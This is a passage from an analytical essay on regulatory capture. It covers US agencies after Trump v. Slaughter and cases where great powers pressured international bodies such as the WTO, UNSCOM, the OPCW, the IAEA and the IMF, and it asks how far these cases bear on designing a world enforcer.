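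White House review is also biased toward checking action. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews whether the benefits of major rules justify their costs. If a rule protects one firm from competition and costs its customers more than anyone gains, this review should reveal it. The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that OIRA is hard to capture because it deals with many industries and subjects. They also want agencies to re-examine old rules regularly, so that a firm that won a favour would have to keep paying to defend it.

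The argument is plausible, but it isn't a test, and Haeder and Yackee's results suggest that business has an advantage in lobbying during review. Every industry also has a reason to lobby an office that sees every major rule. And reviewing proposed rules doesn't address an agency's failure to propose them, which matters if corrosive capture is now the more common kind. Livermore and Revesz recognise this and want OIRA to review inaction as well.

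### Durability

Politicians can remove most of these safeguards or use them for other purposes. Until 2025, independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were largely exempt from OIRA's review, and the president could remove their leaders only for causes such as neglect of duty. Both arrangements limited the White House's control over how the agencies treated particular firms.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to OIRA. He exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy, but not its regulation of banks. The order gave Livermore and Revesz's safeguard a much wider reach, but also gave the president more influence over agencies that Congress had meant to insulate from presidential control.

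A month later Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the only reason she received was that her continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. She sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection.

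According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues in the government's name. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections against dismissal, which now look unlikely to survive. Critics quoted in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) fear that the president could target one of these agencies, the nuclear regulator. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing that institution's "distinct historical tradition".

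Supporters of the ruling talk more about accountability than capture, but their argument applies to both. Chief Justice Roberts, quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, wrote that only officials whom the president can remove are accountable to him, "and the President to the people". Caruso (2026), writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal group that favours the ruling, argues in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that independent commissioners had "no meaningful check on their power" when they made policy and brought cases affecting millions of people. If an industry captured such a commission, a president who wanted to fix it might have to wait years for the members' terms to end.

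Airline deregulation gives this view some support. Presidents Ford and Carter ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of the airlines by choosing new leaders for it, though they had no general power to dismiss commissioners at will. The case therefore supports letting presidents appoint regulators more than letting them fire regulators for disagreeing.

The appeal to voters is also weaker than it sounds. Stigler's point that voters must judge many policies at once applies at least as much to a president as to a member of Congress. Hardly anyone will change their vote for president because the FTC dropped a case against a software company.

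The opposing worry is that presidential control changes who captures the agency. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. Loyalty to a president isn't the same as loyalty to an industry, and an elected president who openly changes an agency's priorities may be carrying out a policy that people voted for. But a firm that wants a favour from the agency now has a reason to seek it from the president, who, unlike a commissioner, can offer lenient treatment from every agency at once.

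Suppose ten independent agencies each have a 20 per cent chance of being captured by the firms they regulate. On average two will be captured, but if the chances are unrelated, the probability of losing all ten is about one in ten million. If one president controls all ten and has the same 20 per cent chance of being captured by a group of firms, the average is still two, but the chance of losing all ten is one in five. The real chances are never completely unrelated, since industries work together and commissioners share a political climate. Even so, central control could leave the average amount of capture unchanged while making the worst outcome far more likely. Presidential control would have to reduce the overall risk considerably to make up for that, and the ruling is too recent for anyone to know whether it will.

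Congress still has some ways to protect agencies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could take back some of their powers, require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or require more than a bare majority of votes. On a commission divided by party, requiring more votes could force the president's appointees to win over a member of the other party. But a president could veto any of these changes, and rules that make it harder for an agency to act also help firms that want it to do nothing. If a commission needs three members present, an industry that wants no enforcement only has to persuade senators to leave enough seats empty.

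## The record of international inspection, lending and enforcement bodies

The international bodies most like a world enforcer inspect weapons sites, judge trade disputes or lend to governments in trouble. Those who try to capture them are usually powerful states, and a state that can't control a body can often disable it or get its head dismissed.

### The World Trade Organization's empty court

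Until 2019 a government that lost a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) could appeal to its Appellate Body. This court had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. Governments fill the seats by consensus, so a single objection can keep a seat empty. The court had repeatedly ruled against American methods of calculating anti-dumping duties. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, because it objected to decisions he had taken part in. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal.

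The United States is still blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and claims to have identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

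That complaint deserves consideration, since a court that adds obligations exceeds its mandate. But the blockade stops every appeal, including those unrelated to the complaint. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal force. At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to judge new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal and the case will stall. Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but the arrangement binds only the governments that join it.

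### American eavesdropping through UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It relied heavily on experts lent by governments. The Iraqis were hiding weapons, and UNSCOM asked the United States to help it find out how.

In early 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American officials gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the intercepted material that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. The same security services protected Saddam Hussein, and newspapers reported that the intercepts had helped the United States target his regime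 in the December 1998 air strikes. The administration replied that UN resolutions had asked governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and it blamed Iraq for using the same people to guard its weapons and its president.

This defence doesn't cover a second operation, which the *Washington Post* reported in March 1999. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to the newspaper's sources, cited in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment to listen to Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM didn't know about the antennas, and the information they collected had nothing to do with its mandate. A White House spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM,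 but wouldn't comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

In both operations the United States exploited the access that UNSCOM had obtained, which no one could have detected from the inspectors' reports alone. Neither operation shows that it dictated UNSCOM's findings. UNSCOM also did much of what the Security Council had created it to do, and a UN panel concluded in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone. This was therefore probably weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms.

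The damage was still serious. Iraq had stopped the inspections in 1998, before newspapers reported the spying, so the reports can't have caused the break. But they made Iraq's accusations of espionage look at least partly true. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and UNSCOM never resumed its inspections.

### The inspectors of 2002 and 2003

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and tried to make the new body harder to exploit. Its inspectors worked for the UN instead of their own governments. Hans Blix, who led it, promised that inspectors would receive intelligence from governments but give none back, according to the Arms Control Association. Its money came from Iraq's oil exports, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*, so no member state could threaten to withhold its dues. The Gujarat trial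 later protected its auditors' pay in much the same way.

UNMOVIC soon came under pressure. By late 2002 the United States and Britain were preparing to invade Iraq on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, kept saying that UNMOVIC was useless. A review of Blix's memoir in The New York Review of Books mentions a newspaper report that Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had asked the CIA to investigate Blix's earlier work at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and was furious when it found nothing damaging.

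By 7 March 2003, when Blix briefed the Security Council, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to the United Nations (2003). Intelligence agencies had described mobile units for making biological weapons, but Blix said his inspectors had found no evidence of such banned activity, and no underground facilities for making or storing chemical or biological weapons. He said finishing the work would take months.

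Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, reported in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that 218 inspections at 141 sites had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also rejected the claim that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, because the evidence suggested they were for rockets. The documents that described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, he reported, were not authentic.

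The inspectors weren't taking Iraq's side. Blix told the Council that Iraq had not given the immediate cooperation its resolution required, and he was making Iraq destroy missiles that could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Until a late stage he had been inclined to believe that Iraq still had illegal weapons, yet he reported that he hadn't found them. That is better evidence of independence than a similar report from someone who had always doubted the claims.

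After the invasion, American search teams found no such weapons either. UNMOVIC had been accurate, but the United States had asked Blix to withdraw his inspectors on 17 March and invaded a few days later. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007, and talk of a permanent inspection agency that could work in other countries came to nothing, according to The Herald.

UNMOVIC had also depended on the United States, the government that was pressing it. Blix had no doubt that Iraq would have kept his inspectors out if American troops hadn't been gathering nearby. The United States had in effect supplied the inspectors' access, and could end that access when it no longer wanted to wait for their findings.

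The IAEA suffered much less. The Bush administration tried to deny ElBaradei a third term, officially because it thought two were enough, though Pomper points out in *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* that his two immediate predecessors had each served at least four. The administration had also reportedly intercepted dozens of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for grounds to force him out. But nobody would stand against him, and no other member of the agency's board supported the American position, according to RFE/RL. The United States gave up in June 2005, and he got his third term.

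### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects its members' chemical industries and checks that they destroy their stockpiles. Its members re-elected him unanimously in May 2000, but less than two years later the United States set out to remove him.

The United States and Japan together paid almost half of the OPCW's budget. The United States alone paid 22 per cent, and an OPCW official said that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed, as Brugger (2002) reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*. In Bustani's account, John Bolton, a senior State Department official, came to his office and gave him 24 hours to resign. Bustani refused.

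In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council for a vote of no confidence. Seventeen members supported the motion, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special session of all the member states, where it needed only two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. On 22 April it won by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. That was 87 per cent of the votes cast but only a third of the 145 member states, so the motion would have failed under the council's rule.

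Bustani says Iraq was the real reason for his removal. He was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, and inspections there might have undermined the case for war. Bolton blames Bustani's incompetence. He told the *New York Times* in 2013 that Bustani "made that argument after we invaded" (reprinted in the Star-Advertiser as *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*). But the American paper that set out the case against Bustani in March 2002, a year before the invasion, already included a complaint about his attempts to involve the OPCW in Iraq. This shows that Iraq was part of the quarrel, though not that it was the main part.

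The complaints about management may have been partly justified. The OPCW was doing only 55 per cent of its planned inspections, and the Americans alleged that Bustani had threatened five governments with punitive inspections after they criticised him. Bustani blamed the cutbacks on an inadequate budget that the United States had imposed. An agency's largest funder can cause this sort of failure and then cite it as grounds for dismissing its head, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is right.

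Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which set aside his dismissal in July 2003 in *Judgment No. 2232*. The OPCW had argued that the decision was political and therefore outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The judges held that dismissing an official before the end of his term is an administrative act even when the motives are political. They also held that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if member states could dismiss them at will. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body, which Bustani had not had.

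The OPCW had to pay José Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, plus €50,000 in damages, though the United States had led the campaign to remove him. He hadn't asked for his job back, and by the time of the judgment the invasion of Iraq was four months old. The judgment gives future agency heads a useful legal argument, but it won't do much to deter a government that wants to remove one of them quickly.

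The OPCW survived Bustani's dismissal and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, while its inspectors were cataloguing Syria's chemical weapons. We can't easily tell whether the dismissal made his successors more cautious, because an inspection that a director is too nervous to propose leaves no record.

### The atomic agency and Iran

The IAEA's independence is in dispute again. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States joined the war, and both bombed nuclear sites. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency has had no access to the most important sites since then, and that a new war that began on 28 February 2026 has damaged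 nuclear facilities again.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the decision and joined Iran in a statement that it risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador had already called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". He argued that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster.

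None of this is good evidence that Western states have captured the agency's inspectors. The inspectors' central finding was that they could not verify what had happened to Iran's nuclear material, and Iran agrees that it has kept them away from the bombed sites. The decision to report Iran was political, but the governments on the board made it. In 2005, while Western officials were complaining that he was too gentle with Iran, ElBaradei said his job was to lay out the facts and member states had to decide what to do about them.

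But an inspectorate can lose its access even if it does nothing wrong. Iran had reason to fear that inspectors' findings about its sites would reach the governments bombing them, especially after American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. A country with such a fear can shut inspectors out, whether or not the fear is justified.

A different concern is that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, is running for UN secretary-general, a post that any of the Security Council's five permanent members can deny him. In October 2026 none of the seven candidates had the support of all five, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). In a November poll three Council members voted against Grossi, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026).

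Grossi is in much the same position as a regulator who hopes for a job in the industry. There is no evidence that he has changed any finding to win votes, and doing so on Iran would be hard because a finding that pleased Washington would annoy Moscow and Beijing. The incentive is more worrying on questions where all five powers agree. For instance, they are the only states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and none of them wants inspectors to scrutinize its own arsenal.

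### Loans, votes and rankings

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and attaches conditions, such as cutting a budget deficit. Member states vote in proportion to their financial shares, which gives the United States by far the largest vote. The UN Security Council has ten temporary members, who serve for two years, and a resolution needs nine of its fifteen votes. A poor country therefore has a valuable vote to trade while it holds a seat.

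Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied up to 314 IMF programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. They found that countries on the Security Council received about 30 per cent fewer conditions. Their earlier *Global horse trading*, which covered 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that temporary members were also more likely to be in an IMF programme at all.

Council membership is a useful measure of political importance because the seats rotate within each region, so a country's turn has little to do with the state of its economy. This helps separate politics from need, which is otherwise hard because an ally that rich states favour may also be in unusual economic trouble.

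Temporary membership might still help a country for some innocent reason, such as more frequent contact with foreign officials. Dreher, Lang and colleagues tested this in *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (2018), using members' votes from 1960 to 2015. Among temporary members that voted with the United States, its allies received more aid directly from it, while less friendly countries received IMF loans. Those that voted against it received neither reward. Contact with foreign officials wouldn't explain why the rewards depended on the vote.

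The influence was partial, since roughly 70 per cent of the conditions remained. Counting conditions is also a crude measure, because one demand to halve a deficit can matter more than ten demands for statistics. Some economists think that many IMF conditions do harm, and if they are right, the favoured countries may have benefited from escaping them. Even so, the Fund treated similar borrowers differently for reasons unrelated to their finances. It has suffered few consequences and remains one of the most powerful international bodies.

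In September 2021 the World Bank ended its *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, after finding problems with its data. In 2017 China had been about to drop from 78th place to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the bank's leaders were negotiating a capital increase for which they wanted China's support. The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank hired to investigate, concluded that aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressured the report's staff. The staff changed some of the data, and China stayed in 78th place. The bank also found irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in a later edition. Georgieva, who was running the IMF by the time the report ended, denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's board kept her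 on.

If WilmerHale was right, China didn't need to threaten anyone, because the bank's leaders knew what China wanted, and they wanted something from China too. This fits Carpenter and Moss's suspicion that implicit deals are more common than explicit ones.

### The ozone panels

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase out most of them. Panels of technical experts advise them on which substitutes work and how soon each use can end. Many experts came from companies that made or used the chemicals, so capture of the panels seems an obvious risk.

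Yet governments tightened the timetable several times, partly on the panels' advice. Rich countries had to stop making halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, by 1994 and chlorofluorocarbons by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Poorer countries had until 2010. The world has now phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances the treaty was meant to eliminate.

Divisions within industry probably helped, as they did with leaded petrol. Firms that sold a substitute wanted the old chemical gone, and a panel member who called a substitute unworkable might be contradicted by another member who already used it. The panels also only advised governments, which made the decisions.

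Industry did better where its interests were more united. Strawberry and tomato growers wanted to keep using methyl bromide, a fumigant that rich countries had agreed to give up by 2005. The treaty allowed exemptions for critical uses, and the United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 use. These exemptions shrank over the following decade. The growers won a delay that harmed the public, but the phase-out still happened.

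### Survival and independence

A body that resists a great power can lose its director, as the OPCW lost Bustani, its access, as UNMOVIC did, or its ability to work, as the Appellate Body did. The IMF, by contrast, did favours for its main shareholders and prospered. The head of such a body may therefore have to choose between its independence and its survival. Domestic agencies face a milder version of this choice, because a company they regulate can't abolish them by withholding money, as a tobacco company can't abolish the Food and Drug Administration.

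Giving in to powerful states doesn't always protect an institution. The UN weapons inspectorate UNSCOM and the World Bank's *Doing Business* report both ended after outsiders learned that a powerful state had benefited from improper favours or access. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, resisted pressure and kept his job.

The cases of ElBaradei and Bustani are especially useful to compare because the same administration tried to remove both men, and Bolton was prominent in both campaigns. Many European governments voted to remove Bustani in 2002, but in 2005 no other member of the IAEA's board would help remove ElBaradei. By then the war had shown that ElBaradei was right about Iraq, which must have made him harder to attack. But support from other states isn't enough if the rules let one state act alone. Although 132 governments are asking for the Appellate Body's return, a single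 objection still keeps it closed.

When an inspection body is disabled, other governments at least know they have no inspector, whereas a captured body might falsely reassure them. In 2003 the United States could push the inspectors in Iraq aside, but it had to go to war without their endorsement.

It is also harder to estimate how common capture is when a great power can disable bodies that resist it. Suppose ten bodies each face an improper demand from a great power, five give in, and the great power then disables three of the five that refused. A survey of the seven survivors would put the rate of capture at 71 per cent, when in fact only 50 per cent of the original ten gave in. A study of only famous confrontations would underestimate the rate, because it would leave out the bodies that gave in quietly.

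The sample is very small, and the cases aren't independent. Blix, ElBaradei and Bustani all clashed with the same American administration, largely over the same country. The United States is the great power in most of the other cases too, partly because its press and former officials disclose such pressure. Russia and China may have applied just as much that nobody has reported.

None of these bodies could coerce a great power. The IMF has leverage only over countries that need its money. The WTO could authorise the winner of a case to retaliate with tariffs, but the winner had to impose them itself. Iraq admitted weapons inspectors because another state's army was waiting at its border, and no army could have forced the United States, Russia or China to do the same.

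## Whether the record carries over to a world enforcer

The case for less pessimism is that some agencies have resisted powerful industries, at least one captured agency changed course, and at least one set of safeguards has worked. Capture is therefore not inevitable, and a well-designed world enforcer might do as well as the better agencies.

The argument is weakest where it moves from agencies to a world enforcer. Moss and Carpenter compare special-interest influence to a chronic disease that is far from fatal but needs constant management. They say much of that management comes from outside the agency, and describe courts and the press as "built deeply into the institutions of American democracy". An agency that resists industry with such outside help might not be able to resist without it.

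### Six conditions for partial capture

Courts have restrained American regulators and sometimes backed them. A treaty could create a world court to do the same for a world enforcer. Its judges could stay in office until their successors arrive, so that no state could disable the court by blocking appointments, as the United States did to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. Getting the enforcer to obey the court would be harder. An American agency that defied the Supreme Court would face a president, a Congress and police forces that it doesn't control. If a world enforcer had the strongest force on earth, nobody could make it obey a judgment. If states kept their own forces, national courts could help by forbidding local officials to carry out orders that the world court had struck down.

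Without an outside court, capture would also be harder to recognise. In ProMarket, Carpenter judges capture against the intent of statutes that courts have upheld. A treaty could replace the statutes, but if the enforcer had final authority to interpret it, nobody could show that the enforcer had broken the treaty.

A rival agency with its own staff and budget can expose a captured one. A treaty body could have two inspectorates, each answering to a different group of states. The evidence from American banks suggests that the value of a second regulator depends on what each regulator can do alone. For a world enforcer, either inspectorate should be able to issue a warning by itself, because a false alarm does limited harm, but both should have to agree before anyone uses force. A singleton could also have rival branches if it were a world republic with a good constitution. But rulers have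 overturned good constitutions before, and under a singleton there would be no foreign government to shelter the opposition.

Reporters would still work in whatever countries remained free, but secrecy would hamper them. An authority that polices dangerous weapons can't publish the designs it finds, so a journalist couldn't check whether it had let a favoured laboratory off. States could send their own security-cleared experts to work inside the enforcer and read its files. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which outside evaluators would work inside them with the same access as employees.

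Elected superiors are the hardest of these conditions to reproduce. Presidents Ford and Carter changed the Civil Aeronautics Board by appointing new leaders, but the world has no electorate to choose such a president. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that if it had one, voter ignorance would be an even worse problem than it is in national democracies. That seems right, since each voter would be one of several billion. National governments would probably supervise the enforcer instead. They know far more than voters do, but some of them aren't elected, and the enforcer would have to police them.

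Comparing regulators with their peers has often exposed lax ones. Nobody would know how lenient state bank examiners were if federal examiners hadn't rated the same banks. A single world authority would have no peer, but its regional offices could check each other's work, and outsiders could repeat a random share of its inspections, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. The Cato Institute also objects that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet" by moving away. This objection is weaker against an authority that enforces only a few rules, because people couldn't escape those rules but could still choose among countries with different taxes, schools and police.

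As a last resort, a government can abolish an agency and start again. The US Interior Department did this after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and Moss and Carpenter mention that France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator. In both cases, a government with authority over the agency built the new one. Member states could do the same for a treaty body, but they could also use that power to punish an enforcer for doing its job. A rule requiring the votes of three-quarters of all members to dismiss the head would have saved José Bustani's job at the chemical weapons inspectorate, but it would also protect a corrupt successor who had the support of just over a quarter of them.

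A treaty body could therefore meet some version of all six conditions, but most of them depend on states keeping enough strength to impose them, and states strong enough to discipline an enforcer may also be strong enough to defy it. An enforcer that could stop any state from building a forbidden weapon would need to be far stronger than today's international bodies, and the stronger it was, the less the six conditions would constrain it. The American record is therefore more encouraging about a world enforcer too weak to stop every state than about one strong enough to do so.

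### Narrow rules and watchful rivals

A world enforcer would also have some advantages over the agencies that Stigler studied, including having fewer favours to offer. The airline board could fix fares and keep out new carriers, whereas a body that may only forbid a few dangerous activities could do little for most industries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because AI threatens the income of many established groups, such as lawyers, banks, hospitals and media companies, and any of them might press the regulator for protection. They would gain much less from pressing a body that could act only against catastrophic risks.

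A narrow purpose also makes it easier to say what counts as misconduct. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024 and asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve. The experts named 14 goals, including innovation, privacy and fairness. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. A regulator with 14 goals can defend almost any decision by citing one of them, which is harder for an enforcer whose only goal is to prevent a certain kind of harm.

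The biotechnology chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), illustrates how narrow a world enforcer's job could be. Companies make DNA to order, and a single company that didn't check its orders could supply anyone with the ingredients of a dangerous virus. As one remedy, the chapter considers an international clearinghouse that would receive and screen every order. The clearinghouse would have no say over prices, but it would see what every laboratory was buying, which competitors would want to know, and someone would have to decide which sequences were dangerous.

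Narrow rules can also require broad powers. If a few people could break a ban by working in a basement, an enforcer might have to monitor a great many private buildings. Whoever controlled the enforcer could use that surveillance for other purposes, as the United States used UN weapons inspectors' access to listen to Iraqi commanders.

Rivalry between states is the best reason to hope that capture of a world enforcer would stay partial. In Stigler's example of the oil quotas, each consumer lost too little to notice. But a state that suspected the enforcer of letting an enemy build a forbidden weapon would have a strong reason to investigate, and an intelligence service to do it with. Influence tends to stay partial when interests are concentrated on both sides, as they would be here.

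However, rivalry protects only against favours that hurt a powerful state. If the few strongest states agreed to exempt themselves from a rule, the others might know about it but be unable to stop them. Public attention would also protect only some decisions. The public would follow a confrontation between the enforcer and a great power, but hardly anyone would follow the technical committee that decided how to measure a violation, and business has had the most influence over obscure decisions.

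### Tyranny and anarchy

Some pessimists fear worse things than favouritism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* finds distrust of world government in Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant. The economist Bryan Caplan estimated the risk of lasting totalitarianism in "The Totalitarian Threat", another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a passage he quoted on the blog site Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also argued that people who turn to world government to address global catastrophic risks could easily be preparing the way for this greater danger.

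Caplan worries mainly about how long totalitarian rule could last. In a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter, he wrote that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. But both countries shared the world with richer and freer ones, whose example was hard to ignore. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, building on Caplan's chapter, argues that a global tyranny could easily last longer and be more oppressive than any before it. The post puts the chance that a world government would become totalitarian within a century or two at far less than 50 per cent, but argues that even a much smaller risk is alarming.

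These arguments are about a full world government, which would presumably run an army and collect taxes. An enforcer of a few rules would do much less. But if it had the strongest force in the world, whoever captured it could expand its duties, so capture is one way Caplan's tyranny might begin. The American cases offer almost no evidence about this danger, because an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can ruin a company by refusing its drug but can't imprison senators who want to reform the agency.

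Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, argued the other side in a talk to people who study catastrophic risks. Hughes had supported world government since 1978 and thought this audience had a strong libertarian bias. After an earlier speaker called the risks of government "quite severe", Hughes agreed that government has risks but replied that "there are also risks of anarchy". *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes renewed support for an international authority, or several, to deal with problems that nation-states can't solve.

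Hughes's reply is fair, because Caplan's 5 per cent risk could be worth taking if the risk without an enforcer were 50 per cent, but not if it were 1 per cent. But there are other alternatives to a world enforcer besides anarchy. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment might defend people against an engineered plague without mass surveillance. Where such a defence is available, the risk of a world enforcer is much harder to justify. There may be no such defence against an arms race that no state can safely leave.

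### Onset and recovery

How long capture lasts matters as much as how often it begins. As an illustration with invented numbers, let a sound enforcer have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling into strong capture, and let r be the yearly chance that a captured one recovers. In the long run falls and recoveries must balance, so

share of time sound × 0.5% = share of time captured × r,

which gives

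share of time captured = 0.5% / (0.5% + r).

Whatever the value of r, a sound enforcer goes 200 years on average before it is captured. If r is 10 per cent, capture then lasts ten years on average, and the enforcer spends about 5 per cent of the time under capture. If r is 0.1 per cent, capture lasts a thousand years on average, and the share rises to about 83 per cent.

The difference takes time to appear. For an enforcer that starts out sound, the chances are:

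| Years after founding | Captured, if r is 10% | Captured, if r is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 38% |
| Long run | 5% | 83% |

Better prevention can't easily make up for slow recovery. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of capture from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent would match the proportional cut the Gujarat rules made in false reports, but an enforcer with the slow recovery rate would still spend half its time captured. To get that share back down to 5 per cent, the designers would have to reduce the yearly chance of capture to about one in 20,000.

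The table also suggests that a treaty that expired after 20 years would avoid most of the long-run risk, because the chance of capture by then is only about 9 per cent with the slow recovery rate. This works only if the enforcer has no say in its own renewal. Even then, a captured enforcer with enough power could ignore the expiry date.

Nobody has measured either probability for a real agency, let alone for a world enforcer. One case can't establish a rate, but if capture typically lasted as long as the Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of the airlines, r would be about 2.5 per cent and the long-run share about 17 per cent. The calculation also assumes r stays constant. A captor with police powers would probably use them to make recovery less likely every year, and then even 83 per cent would be too low. Caplan's scenario requires this sort of entrenchment. With r at 0.1 per cent, a period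 of capture has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but with r at 10 per cent it has almost no chance.

### Why the weak and strong test misleads here

It is sensible to ask whether a captured mining regulator is still better than none. But an enforcer that prevents a catastrophe would pass that test almost however badly it behaved, because the alternative is the catastrophe.

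Suppose an enforcer costs 100 to run and prevents a catastrophe that would do 10,000 worth of harm. Suppose also that its captors do 3,000 worth of harm by jailing their critics, extorting money from poor countries and rigging elections. The public is still 6,900 better off than with no enforcer, so this counts as weak capture. It would still count as weak with any amount of harm up to 9,900.

That verdict is partly right. If the only choice is between this enforcer and the catastrophe, people should keep the enforcer, however much they hate it. But if a better enforcer could do the same job with a net benefit of 9,500, that becomes the benchmark, and the same abuses count as strong capture. A captured enforcer could avoid that label by preventing any replacement from becoming available, so the more completely it eliminated its alternatives, the weaker its capture would be by the formula.

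The benefit is also very hard to check. When an enforcer succeeds, there is no catastrophe to measure, so people have to rely on estimates of the danger, many of which would come from the enforcer. Its captors could justify more abuse by exaggerating the danger.

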